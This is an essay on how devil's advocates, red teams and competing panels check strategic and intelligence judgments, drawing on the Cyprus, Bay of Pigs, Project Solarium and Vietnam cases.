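# Red teams, devil's advocates and competitive analysis as checks on strategic judgment

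## What devil's advocates, red teams and competing panels do

An organisation appoints devil's advocates to argue against a judgment it already holds, red teams to attack it, and competing panels to work it out again independently. That judgment, which the organisation passes to decision-makers, is its prevailing assessment. Governments use these groups mainly in intelligence and defence. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate office after failing to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973. In 1976 the United States had panels of outsiders, known as Team B, make their own assessment of Soviet forces and aims alongside its own analysts.

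Strategic assessments are hard to test in advance. A government that wants to know whether its neighbour will invade next month can only collect and interpret signs, and the neighbour is probably hiding the most important ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a manual for American military analysts, classes most intelligence questions as questions of judgment, where answers vary widely in quality, and only a few as questions of fact, with one correct answer.

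Later events also reveal less than one might expect about whether a forecast was right or made a difference. If a government mobilises on a warning and its neighbour does not attack, the warning may have been false or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack. No one can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing. An attack refutes a forecast of peace, but it is still unclear whether a better forecast would have changed what the government did. American analysts wrongly played down the danger of a coup in Cyprus in July 1974. According to the CIA officer Richard Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, the mistake did not lull policymakers, partly because some of them did not know what the analysts were saying and others did not care.

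### How a consensus hardens

Shryock was a leading figure in a small staff that wrote seven post-mortems on American intelligence between 1973 and 1975. In November 1974, while officials debated whether to create a formal procedure for challenging assessments, he named three "occupational hazards" of analysts in a memorandum, the CIA's *Challenge Mechanism* (1974).

The first is preconception, the habit of discounting information that contradicts a long-held conviction. In the Cyprus case, analysts had warned for months that the Greek military ruler, Dimitrios Ioannidis, wanted to unite the island with Greece. In early July they backed away from that warning, relying on an untested source who said he would not move soon. According to the post-mortem, they had perhaps reassured themselves by reasoning that a move on Cyprus risked war with Turkey, that only an irrational man would run that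 risk, and that Ioannidis was not irrational. Within days Athens had sponsored a coup on the island, and Turkey invaded within the week. Reports of troops and ships do little to correct such reasoning, because its weak premise is about what a leader thinks is worth the risk.

The second hazard is what Shryock called reinforcing consensus, in which individual analysts' doubts are lost in the collective view. Agreement also spreads between organisations, as when Israel's confidence in 1973 strengthened the Americans' own. Consensus can do harm even when it is right. About a year and a half before India's nuclear test of May 1974, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgment of the US agencies, concluded that India could explode a device at almost any time. Reporting on the subject then nearly stopped, and intelligence publications ignored the possibility in the months before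 the test. Shryock recalled that the post-mortem gave only a frustrating "perhaps" on whether the agencies had felt they could relax after issuing the estimate.

The last of the three is absorption in daily reporting, which Shryock called the current intelligence syndrome. Analysts complained of too much mail but insisted on reading all of it because they trusted nobody else to digest it. In May 1975, those covering Southeast Asia were worn out by the fall of Cambodia and South Vietnam. They knew from radio broadcasts that South Korea had told its merchant ships to avoid the Gulf of Siam, but they drew no conclusion about American ships. Within a week, Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*.

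These diagnoses were made with hindsight and come from a series that dealt almost entirely with failures. They make the hazards believable but cannot show how often analysts with the same habits got things right.

### One assessment, challenged in different ways

In an invented case, an intelligence service reports that the neighbour's army, massing near the border, is only exercising. The army exercises there every autumn and has always gone home. This year it has also called up reservists and moved ammunition forward, but the analysts reason that the neighbour would lose a war and knows it.

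A **devil's advocate** is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment, whatever they believe themselves. Here the advocate uses the analysts' file to argue that an attack is coming. The advocate first has to establish what the analysts claim and what they assume, which is often difficult. David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who wrote a history of the Israeli office, complain that analysts mostly fail to state an argument firmly or separately enough for a critic to attack it (Kobi Michael's review, *Intelligence Supervision*, INSS, 2024). The advocate then goes through the reports and finds that troops near the border fit an exercise and an attack equally well, but ammunition moved forward fits an attack better. The analysts' case also depends largely on the belief that the neighbour will fight only if it can win, which nothing in the file supports.

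The advocate would in any case have argued that the neighbour was going to attack, so the minister can learn about the neighbour only from the advocate's arguments, not from the disagreement itself. Disagreement that someone has been told to voice is called assigned dissent. An analyst who expected an attack and said so would be voicing genuine dissent.

A **red team** attacks a plan or assessment from outside, often by reasoning as the adversary would. Its members might play the neighbour's general staff and ask what they would do about an opponent who has watched them exercise every autumn. They might choose to seize a strip of land under cover of the yearly exercise and immediately call for talks, which would serve their purposes without winning a war. The analysts' argument that the neighbour would lose a war therefore rules out less than they supposed, though the scenario isn't evidence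 that the neighbour has such a plan. The same team could also probe its own side's defences and work out how many days' warning a mobilisation needs.

In **competitive analysis**, two or more teams judge the same question from the same evidence and write separate reports. For example, a second team might get the same file as the first and be asked what a neighbour's army will do in the next thirty days, without seeing the first team's answer. Unlike a devil's advocate, the second team is free to reach the same conclusion, and may well do so. Agreement is then some evidence that the conclusion is right, though weaker evidence if both teams trained in the same place. If the teams disagree, a reader can look for the piece of evidence or the assumption that they treated differently.

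In **dialectical inquiry**, a second group reverses the assumptions behind a plan and builds a full counter-plan on them, rather than only criticising the original. In the example, the group would assume an attack and give the minister a complete programme of mobilisation and diplomacy, to be debated against the original plan, which was based on the assumption of an exercise.

Practitioners use the names loosely. The Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), the current British guide, defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help somebody decide better, which describes devil's advocates and competing panels equally well. According to Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli*, Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* covers simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses. *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza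 (2023), treats the terms as synonyms, or as techniques with the single purpose of sharpening thinking. The techniques may share that purpose, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

### The Promoter of the Faith

The original devil's advocate, or *advocatus diaboli*, was the nickname of the Promoter of the Faith, a Catholic Church official who raised objections to each candidate for sainthood. The pope decides whether to canonise a candidate. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* dates the office to 1587.

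The office of devil's advocate shrank in 1983 but did not disappear, though many accounts say it ended then. Under the rules in John Paul II's *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (1983), local bishops gather the evidence, and officials called relators study it and prepare the case file. One Promoter of the Faith remains, now as a chairman rather than an opponent. He runs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. He also attends the cardinals' meeting as an expert without a vote.

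Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza think the number of saints then soared because nobody was left to object. They write that there were more new saints in the two decades after 1983 than in the two thousand years before. The best available counts, in Barro and McCleary's *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints* (2017), leave out martyrs because popes often canonise them in large groups (Francis canonised 813 at once). On these counts, John Paul II canonised 80 people between 1978 and 2005, against 199 in the whole earlier record, so the two-decade claim is wrong unless martyrs make up the difference. Beatifications did rise sharply. John Paul II made 319, while all his predecessors since 1590 together made 259.

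The timing does not fit well with the story that reforming the devil's advocate's office caused the rise in canonisations. Popes canonised 84 non-martyrs from 1590 to early 1922 and 80 more in the 56 years to 1978. The pace had therefore risen more than fivefold before John Paul II reformed the office. It roughly doubled again under him, though his total includes the years before the reform, and it kept rising under his successors although the office did not change again.

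Canonisations also rose for many other reasons. The 1983 reforms cut the miracles required from at least two to one at each stage, and the wait between a candidate's death and the opening of a case has dropped from fifty years to five. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, found that the rate of canonisation depends strongly on how many beatified candidates are waiting, and that number rose from 105 in 1978 to 344 in 2005. They also found that popes beatify more people where Protestants compete hard with Catholics, and that John Paul II was exceptional even after allowing for factors such as the Catholic population and the length of his reign. Because so much changed together, nobody can tell from the totals how much effect the devil's advocate had.

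A clear drop in rejections would not show whether the Promoter improved the Church's judgment either, because an official who blocked good and bad candidates alike would also have kept the number of canonizations down. Answering that question would require knowing his objections in each case and what became of them.

### Choices in setting up a critic

Shryock warned in his memorandum against a rival group with the same knowledge and background as the analysts, because it would have the same weaknesses. He preferred old China hands, former Kremlinologists, or a bright young case officer just back from abroad. Whoever appoints critics can also choose them for the answer they are likely to give. This is one route to capture, in which a party with a stake in the answer controls a checking body through its members, its question or its audience. Shryock later wrote that policymakers who review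 intelligence may want to blame it for a failed policy, and that analysts who review themselves tend to deny that anything went wrong. He wanted reviewers who knew the work and had no stake in the result. They may be scarce, since people usually learn a subject by working on it.

The question a panel is given can matter as much as who sits on it. The Defense Intelligence Agency lists "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which presumes that the weapons exist, among its examples of badly posed issues. In the invented case, even a brilliant and independent panel could miss the war if it were asked how long the exercise will last.

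Critics who read only the finished assessment see just the evidence its writers thought worth citing, while those who read everything take on the analysts' backlog and perhaps their habits. Shryock leaned towards less reading, and thought it an advantage that his ideal critic did not follow every piece of current intelligence. But the Israeli experience shows that analysts can dismiss a critic who has missed a detail, and that a small office falls further behind as the material grows.

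The critics' audience matters at least as much. Shryock wanted challenges to go to the analysts, who would be free to ignore them, but he reported that Henry Kissinger did not consider a warning a warning unless it reached Kissinger himself. Dissent that goes straight to the top may escape checking. In February 1975 the heads of the US agencies were meeting to approve an estimate on the Middle East when one member produced some very recent reports, and they immediately changed a key judgment to say that the Arabs might attack Israel within days. That member's agency had just published an alarmist paper with a distorted picture of Soviet-Egyptian relations. The review that followed recommended sending a challenged estimate back to its analysts for checking, but nothing came of it. Unintended readers can do damage too. The post-mortem programme ended in late 1975, largely, in Shryock's view,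 because a hostile House committee had obtained the reports and used them against the agencies.

Finally, critics may object to every judgment or only to some. The Promoter of the Faith had to object in every case. Under Shryock's scheme, anyone in the agencies who thought an assessment was badly wrong could write a challenge, which in effect provided a channel for genuine dissent. Rare objections are likely to get more attention. But someone must choose when to object, and if the people who hold the prevailing assessment choose, they will probably skip the judgments they feel surest of.

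### Being right, or making others think

How these checks should be arranged depends on whether the critic is meant to be right where the prevailing assessment is wrong or to make the people who hold that assessment think harder. Shryock's memorandum describes the second aim. He wanted to remind and nudge analysts who might have overlooked something, and his scheme did not require the challenger's own view to be correct. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza also favor the second aim. They ask whether the Israeli office should be judged by how often it was right or wrong, and conclude, in the passage that INSS's reviewer singles out, that its success lies in encouraging "competition over the interpretation" rather than in the accuracy of its assessments.

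The two aims call for different evidence. If the advocate in the invented case argues that the neighbour will attack and the army goes home, the advocate has failed as a forecaster. But the argument served the second aim if it led the analysts to order photographs of the ammunition depots, or to admit that their confidence rested on a guess about the neighbour's motives. The second aim is attractive partly because an office that promises only to stimulate thought can claim success after any outcome. Testing that claim requires evidence that the office's work changed something, such as the wording of a judgment, an order for intelligence collection or a plan. If the analysts read the advocate's paper and send the minister the same assessment as before, the office has failed by this standard too.

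## The case for assigning someone to disagree

The best-known argument for appointing a dissenter comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who studied why groups of able people make disastrous decisions. The main case in his *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers approved a CIA plan to land a small brigade of Cuban exiles in Cuba, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

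### How a close group loses its doubts

*Groupthink*, Janis's article on the same research, defines groupthink as the thinking of a close-knit group whose members want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Fear plays a smaller part in this than one might expect. Members who feel accepted worry less about being punished for objecting, but they also come to value the group's unity for its own sake, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. The desire to agree is strongest in a crisis, when agreement reassures people who share responsibility for a dangerous choice.

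People in a group who have doubts tend to keep quiet, and the others take their silence for agreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, sent President Kennedy a memorandum opposing it but asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president raised more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once, and he left Schlesinger out when he polled the group at the most important meeting. The consensus wasn't real, since the president, Rusk and the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, had widely different assumptions about the plan.

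Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink, including self-censorship, pressure on doubters, and the illusion of unanimity. The others are a sense of invulnerability, explaining away warnings, unquestioned belief in the group's morality, crude stereotypes of the enemy, and "mindguards" such as Rusk, who keep unwelcome news from the group.

In October 1962 almost the same people dealt with the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Janis regards their handling of it as a great success. Since the membership had hardly changed, he credits the changes that Kennedy had made to the way the group worked. He drew nine recommendations from this case and from the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War:

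- The leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism of his own views.
- Leaders who hand a question to a group do not state their preferences at the start.
- Several outside groups work on the same question under different leaders.
- Members discuss the matter with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back.
- Outside experts attend in turn and challenge the core members.
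- At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group weighs alternatives.
- The group spends a good deal of time on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- It sometimes splits into subgroups under different chairmen.
- After a preliminary agreement, it holds a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts.

The devil's advocate is one of Janis's nine measures, and he expected everyone else to criticise as well. He admitted that open criticism could prolong debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, leave people angry or dejected, and set a leader against the group. He also recognised that outside panels might leak information.

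The main criticism of Janis's work is that he picked four failures and two successes, already knowing how each had ended, and then searched the records for symptoms. A reader who knows that an invasion failed will easily see suppressed doubt in a silent adviser, but if it had succeeded, the same silence might look like confidence. Janis also infers a group's belief in its own morality mostly from what members did not say. Finally, six hand-picked cases cannot show how often harmonious groups decide well or quarrelsome ones decide badly.

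The advisers were nearly the same in both Cuban crises, but other differences weaken the comparison. By 1962 these men had been publicly humiliated, which could have made them more careful under any procedure. In 1961 they were judging a plan that the CIA brought to them, whereas in 1962 they had photographs of the missiles and drew up the options themselves. Janis accepts that faulty intelligence deserves much of the blame for the 1961 failure, though he adds that no adviser questioned it. Case histories like these make the mechanism plausible, but experiments are needed to find out whether a devil's advocate counteracts it.

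### What an assignment is supposed to add

Dissenters are often penalised for speaking up. When Bill Moyers, an aide with doubts about the Vietnam War, arrived at a meeting, President Johnson greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Supporters of assigned dissent think it protects dissenters, because colleagues cannot take an objection as a sign of disloyalty when the speaker's job is to object. Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025), who have all served as British civil servants, make this argument to the British government in *Project Solarium*. They want officials to argue for rival strategies in front of ministers, and expect people with an assigned side to speak freely without risk to their careers.

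The protection may weaken when the job is permanent. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, the historians of Israel's devil's-advocate office, write that its founding idea was to shock and unsettle. According to INSS's reviewer, they found that this approach strains the office's relations with the analysts, sometimes personally, and can cut it off from discussions it needs to follow. They recommend more conversation with the analysts, so that criticism feels less like an attack. That might reduce the strain, but critics who depend on the analysts' goodwill have a reason to soften what they write.

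Protecting doubters also does nothing when nobody has doubts. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American naval commanders in Hawaii were sure Japan would not dare to attack, because that would start a war the United States would win. When Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, a landmark near Honolulu. Janis found no sign that the group had tried to see the situation as Japan's leaders did. An officer with a standing duty to argue the opposite view would have had to make the case that Japan would attack Hawaii, whether or not he believed it.

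This second argument fits Janis's account of groupthink better than the argument about personal risk. If members of a close group come to believe in the majority's plan, they will have few objections to raise even when they are free to speak, so someone has to look for objections. A permanent office also keeps looking in quiet years, when few leaders would think of appointing a critic. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza make this point in a motto: "Without an institution of supervision, there is no culture of supervision". Some supporters add that foreseeing one war would make up for decades of error.

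The third argument is that analysts who expect a rival to attack their paper have a reason to find its weak assumptions first and either defend or admit them. Readers then get a better paper even if the rival is wrong, and perhaps even if the rival never responds. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza therefore judge the Israeli office by the competition it creates, which they think pushes analysts to make clear, to themselves and their readers, what their judgments are based on.

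Their own complaint about vaguely stated arguments counts against this, because they made it almost fifty years after the office opened. Assessments might have been even vaguer without the office, but rivalry was supposed to fix the problem and evidently had not.

### Project Solarium

Supporters' favourite example is a secret exercise that President Eisenhower ordered in his first months in office. He had inherited a Cold War strategy that required ever higher military spending, and defence already took 68 per cent of the federal budget in 1952. On 8 May 1953 he discussed the alternatives in the White House solarium with his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), a study of how historians have interpreted the exercise, gives one account in which Dulles argued that time was on the Soviet side and the United States had to act more forcefully. Eisenhower disagreed,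 but instead of overruling Dulles he called for a contest between three strategies.

The next day his national security assistant, Robert Cutler, wrote that each team should prepare its strategy as "an advocate works up a case for court presentation". A separate panel drafted detailed instructions. Three teams of seven then spent about six weeks at the National War College in Washington, with the same core documents and a cover story for outsiders. Smith and colleagues stress that the teams worked independently, but the plan attached to *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (Eisenhower, 1953) also provided for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas.

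Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, summarised the instructions and the reports:

| Team and chairman | Assigned strategy | Cost, as the team saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force A, the diplomat George Kennan | Keep up Western strength for years and exploit Soviet weaknesses, without materially raising the risk of general war | About $40 billion a year in the long run, perhaps somewhat more |
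| Task Force B, Major General James McCormack | Complete a line around the Soviet bloc and make clear that any military advance across it means general war | No lower than present spending, but steadier, with no more wars on the periphery |
| Task Force C, Vice Admiral Richard Conolly | Disrupt and weaken the Soviet bloc, accepting greater risks | About $60 billion a year at first, below $45 billion by 1958 |

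The reports brought the dispute between Eisenhower and Dulles into the open. Kennan's team argued that Soviet power would decline if the West stayed strong, while Conolly's concluded that time had been working against the United States and would continue to do so unless someone reversed the trend. Supporters of assigned disagreement can fairly cite this as a case of rival teams exposing an assumption, although the organisers had written part of the disagreement into the exercise by instructing Kennan's team to assume that time could be made to favour the West.

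On 16 July the teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials. Cutler, in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted beforehand that the president wanted two hours for each team and all questions at the end, so that they would not shorten the later presentations. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff presentation. He thought the similarities between the strategies mattered more than the differences, and asked the teams to combine the best features into one policy. The teams refused, and Cutler reported that they disagreed about Soviet intentions and could produce only a "watered-down position". The president seemed "very put out" and left Cutler to arrange the next steps.

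The council's staff therefore wrote summaries, which members of the teams checked, and its Planning Board turned the material into policy over the following months. In October the National Security Council (1953) adopted the resulting statement of basic security policy, NSC 162/2. Its references include a July memorandum on Solarium. The statement centered on containment, which Kennan had devised under President Truman to prevent further Soviet expansion. According to the National Park Service, the new policy relied on an atomic strike force that could deter the Soviet Union at a cost the country could afford.

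It is hard to say how much of this came from Solarium. According to Hudson, the historian William Pickett compared the three teams' reports with a draft policy of 30 July and found elements of each: a strong retaliatory force and self-reliant allies from Kennan's team, a public warning line from McCormack's and limited "aggressive actions" from Conolly's. But Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, recalled that Solarium did not produce the policy directly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their own study, and the military and the Treasury fought over the budget well after the teams had finished.

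There is also serious doubt that the contest was open. The historian Richard Immerman argued that Eisenhower "stacked the deck" to get the strategy he already wanted. In his account, Eisenhower passed over Paul Nitze, the main author of Truman's more militarised strategy, and chose Kennan to lead the containment team. The May plan still listed Nitze as an ordinary member, but he was not on the team at the July meeting. Andrew Goodpaster, a colonel on Conolly's team and later a close aide to Eisenhower, said in 1982 that the president had put him there to moderate its proposals. The organisers had also considered preventive war as an option but dropped it early.

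Immerman's evidence is circumstantial, and a president may have good reasons for putting a moderate on an aggressive team. But the handling of defence spending supports the same conclusion. All three teams thought the country could afford the defence it needed, and Kennan's team recommended keeping taxes level or raising them. Eisenhower had entered office wanting to restrain spending, and NSC 162/2 still called for military strength "at the lowest feasible cost". The teams' agreement seems to have changed his mind very little.

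If Eisenhower had already settled on containment, Solarium is not evidence that competing advocates improved his choice, though the exercise may still have helped him carry it out. Bowie said that Eisenhower wanted officials to hear the arguments and then hear him announce the decision, and Goodpaster said that the exercise deepened inexperienced advisers' understanding. Both men had served Eisenhower, and their recollections were recorded at least fourteen years later. Solarium is also an imperfect test of assigned dissent, because Kennan was arguing for a policy he had invented and believed in.

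### What the case depends on

All three arguments depend on a critic who knows enough to find the weak point. Solarium's teams included some of the best-informed officials in Washington, who worked full time and had authority to see whatever they needed. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza write that the small Israeli office, usually called the Review Department, is falling behind in technical skill as well as in reading. An ill-informed critic may do harm, because analysts who easily rebut a weak criticism can become more confident in their views.

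Someone with influence also has to read the critic's work and be able to judge it. In 2018 Congress set up a Cyberspace Solarium Commission modeled on the 1953 exercise. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought the original had succeeded better partly because it had a single client, the president, who knew the subject deeply. The Israeli paper likewise found that the Review Department was more effective when the chief of military intelligence trusted its head. The department's influence therefore depends partly on the goodwill of the officer responsible for the assessments it challenges.

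Even a dissent that is read carefully is little use once the decision has been made. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to tell his advisers why he opposed the invasion. After Fulbright spoke, Kennedy went on to the next item without asking what anyone thought. An appointed devil's advocate could have given the same speech at less risk to his career, but Kennedy could have moved on just as easily.

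## The case against assigned dissent, and what its critics prefer

After the October 1973 war, the United States considered a devil's-advocate procedure of its own. Officials discussed it for more than a year, and most of those who would have had to work with it advised against it. They wrote and approved assessments for a living, so they knew the work, but they also had the most to lose from an independent critic.

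### Colby's "automatic challenge"

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel only a month after William Colby became Director of Central Intelligence, the official who headed the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. In a CIA bulletin dated the day of the attack, analysts wrote that neither side seemed bent on starting a war and that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's cautious president. Colby admitted to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had given no clear warning. Both men blamed interpretation more than missing facts, and Colby concluded that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

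Few people objected at this stage. One official, summarising the first proposals in late 1973, wrote that "everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and that the quarrel would be over the details. In January 1974 Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, reported that one of his staff had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and asked how to make the role permanent. Graham thought it might help most with National Intelligence Estimates that the agencies passed unanimously year after year. He suggested printing the advocate's case in an annex, clearly labelled as an artificial position.

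Colby's staff finished a feasibility paper in November 1974, about five months late. They had tried out a devil's advocate three times by then, but they based the paper mainly on interviews with current and former heads of the offices that produced assessments. They also interviewed the national intelligence officers, the senior officials who oversaw the drafting of estimates. The staff chose these people because no scheme could work without them. The paper's evidence on whether analysts needed an outside critic therefore came mainly from the analysts' own managers.

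The options in the paper ranged from a single challenger appointed for the occasion, through a panel of three or four eminent people, to an office as large as the whole staff of national intelligence officers. The drafters observed that managers generally found the options "least likely to have a real impact" the most acceptable. The managers may have been protecting their territory, or they may have honestly expected a powerful critic to do more harm than good. The interviews could not establish which. Either way, a scheme that depended on the managers' consent was likely to be weak.

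George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, replied in February 1975 with a memorandum called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are, and that doing so suggested a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts. This misses Graham's point, since one can want a check on unanimous estimates without thinking that most of them are mistaken. Carver did accept that papers needed particular care when they were nearly unanimous or when an error could be disastrous, but he thought the officer in charge could provide it by ensuring a full debate.

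Later that month Graham's successor, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. For most papers the national intelligence officers would report serious disagreements. A devil's advocate would come in only when a paper was unusually important, plainly controversial or dangerous if wrong. The advocate, a senior officer, would stay with the paper from start to finish, gather other people's dissents and write one too. Where a mistake could do very serious damage, the advocate would also contribute to a written report for Colby or the board of agency heads. But Carver, who had just argued that the agencies did not need such an elaborate procedure, would decide when to appoint an advocate.

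No known record shows that Colby made a decision. Only weeks before Wilson wrote, the review of the Cyprus failure had recommended using a devil's advocate. In 1982, nine years after Colby's request, a panel of senior reviewers was still proposing to try the technique on one or two subjects. Many of the period's other attempts to improve analysis also lapsed. According to Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq war.

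### The managers' objections

Some of the people interviewed in 1974 thought the role pushes whoever plays it towards "increasingly extreme positions", partly because everyone knows it is an act. This is plausible because an advocate who doesn't hold the view loses little by overstating it. But Project Solarium is some evidence against this, since Eisenhower was struck more by the teams' similarities than by their differences. The joint sessions and the moderate on Conolly's team may have kept the teams' positions close, so the drift towards extremes may be real but preventable.

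The effect of an extreme argument also depends on who hears it. Analysts who know the subject can discard the exaggeration and keep whatever exposed a weak assumption, but a minister with ten minutes to spare may not be able to tell the two apart.

A second objection concerned these outside readers. One national intelligence officer asked what the agencies should do after citing a devil's advocate's position: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" The agencies would have no reason to think the position was correct, and Carver expected it to confuse people. Graham's labelled annex is open to this objection, because its readers would know that no agency held the view.

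An artificial dissent can still be useful if readers learn from it what to look for or insure against. A former estimates official suggested that estimates should be as firm as the evidence allowed, with a worst-case analysis added wherever being wrong would seriously harm American interests. In the invented case of the neighbour's autumn exercise, a minister learns almost nothing from reading that an attack is conceivable, but can order photographs after reading that an attacking army would have to bring up bridging equipment by Thursday. Shryock's scheme avoided the problem by sending challenges to the analysts rather than to policymakers.

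The managers' most widely shared view was that judgments should be challenged early, by the people doing the work. They wanted drafters, branch chiefs and colleagues in other agencies to question judgments at every step. They were surely right about timing, since a critic who comes in after the draft is finished has to persuade people to undo weeks of work, and papers for the National Security Council often had very tight deadlines. But most of these people had been in place in October 1973, and their questioning had not prevented the failure that started the discussion. Shryock's complaint about reinforcing consensus was that colleagues who question one another can end up sharing the same mistake.

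The ordinary process had also become weaker. Until 1973 a Board of National Estimates reviewed every estimate, and one or more of its members in effect acted as devil's advocates. Once the board was gone, offices organised around daily reporting did much of the drafting, which Shryock considered a hazard in itself. The managers were therefore recommending reliance on a process that had recently lost its most independent reviewers. Their point about timing doesn't apply to an outside critic who joins at the beginning, as Wilson proposed.

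### Cures with side effects

Three years later Richard Betts, a political scientist and former National Security Council staff member, made a more general argument against such reforms. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) held that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and reforms made after a disaster fade. He thought most proposed cures, including devil's advocates, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

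A rule that made leaders trust analysts more would have helped in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. It would have hurt in October 1973, when officials made largely the opposite mistake by disregarding signs of war that contradicted finished assessments. Assigned dissent has a similar drawback, because an office that weakens confidence in wrong assessments will sometimes weaken confidence in right ones. Leaders may also stop listening to dissent after false alarms. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, wrongly expected war in May 1973. By October, when he was right, he had lost the standing to argue with his intelligence officers.

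Betts also listed six reforms others had proposed for Israel after the war, such as a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit, and named an American counterpart for each. The United States had built all of these at one time or another, and the same war still surprised it. This is good evidence that such bodies are not enough to prevent surprise, but it is weaker evidence on whether they make surprise less likely, because nobody knows how many other surprises they prevented.

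The point about time is harder to answer. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the council's staff he never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. Every challenge sent to a minister takes up some of the few minutes available for the assessment itself. This is a reason to use devil's advocates rarely, or to keep their work among analysts. Wilson's compromise would largely have met this objection. Betts does not seem to have opposed modest changes. The Federation of American Scientists, in a summary of his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports his advice that prudent reformers should prefer incremental changes to radical ones.

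Critics also worry about capture, since whoever appoints the dissenters can more or less decide the conclusion. The usual example is Team B in 1976, which critics accuse of starting from the answer it was meant to test. Wilson's scheme could be captured less visibly, by an official who dislikes challenges and never asks for one. Leaders can also capture the process by arranging weak opposition. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, cites several writers who had noticed officials slipping "straw man" options into policy papers. An inept devil's advocate serves the same purpose, because the leader can reject the argument and feel that the other side has been heard.

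Ordinary review is just as open to capture. A division chief who reviews a subordinate's draft also has a stake in it, but nobody calls that capture because it is the normal arrangement. The risk is a good reason to have someone other than the people under review appoint the critics, but a weaker reason to do without critics.

### George Ball as the house dissenter

George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department until September 1966, opposed the American war in Vietnam almost from the start. In 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending troops would lead to three hundred thousand men in the paddies and jungles within five years, and Kennedy told him he was crazy. Ball (1971) recalled in *Interview I* that by the summer of 1963 he had found no sympathy for his view that the United States should get out. From October 1964 to the middle of 1966 he argued his case to President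 Johnson in a series of memoranda. The one dated 1 July 1965 began, "The South Vietnamese are losing the war to the Viet Cong," as quoted by ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats. Johnson greatly enlarged the American force within weeks, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site.

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who served both presidents, thought Johnson's circle had made Ball harmless by welcoming him. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called this "the domestication of dissenters". Once Ball began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and occasionally asked him to speak his piece. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson saw the same pattern in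 Johnson's "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" greeting to Bill Moyers, which he described as affectionate. Thomson himself had enjoyed being a senior official's "favorite dove".

In Thomson's account, the role that is meant to protect dissenters made Ball easier to ignore. Everyone could think he was only doing his job, although he believed every word he said.

Several of Ball's own recollections fit this. In *Interview II*, Ball (1971) described a meeting in about mid-1965 at which a group of elder statesmen urged Johnson to hit North Vietnam hard. At the end Johnson turned to him and asked, "All right, George, what's your contrary opinion?" Ball gave it and made no impression. Johnson also used to say that he could predict, before any thirty-day bombing pause had begun, that Ball would argue against resuming the bombing. At another such meeting in November 1967, after leaving the department, Ball delivered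 "my customary dissent; and that was the end of it". By then his listeners learned no more from the fact that he disagreed than they would have from an appointed advocate's disagreement.

His memoranda also became milder. Ball explained that he was fighting a "rearguard action" and had to concede whatever Johnson had already decided, or his colleagues would have stopped taking him seriously. A reader of only the 1966 papers might think he had approved of much of the war. The CIA's managers feared the opposite in role-players, a drift to extremes. Thomson called the motive the "effectiveness" trap, in which officials give way on today's issue to keep their influence for a later one. An appointed critic with no further ambitions might be less prone to it.

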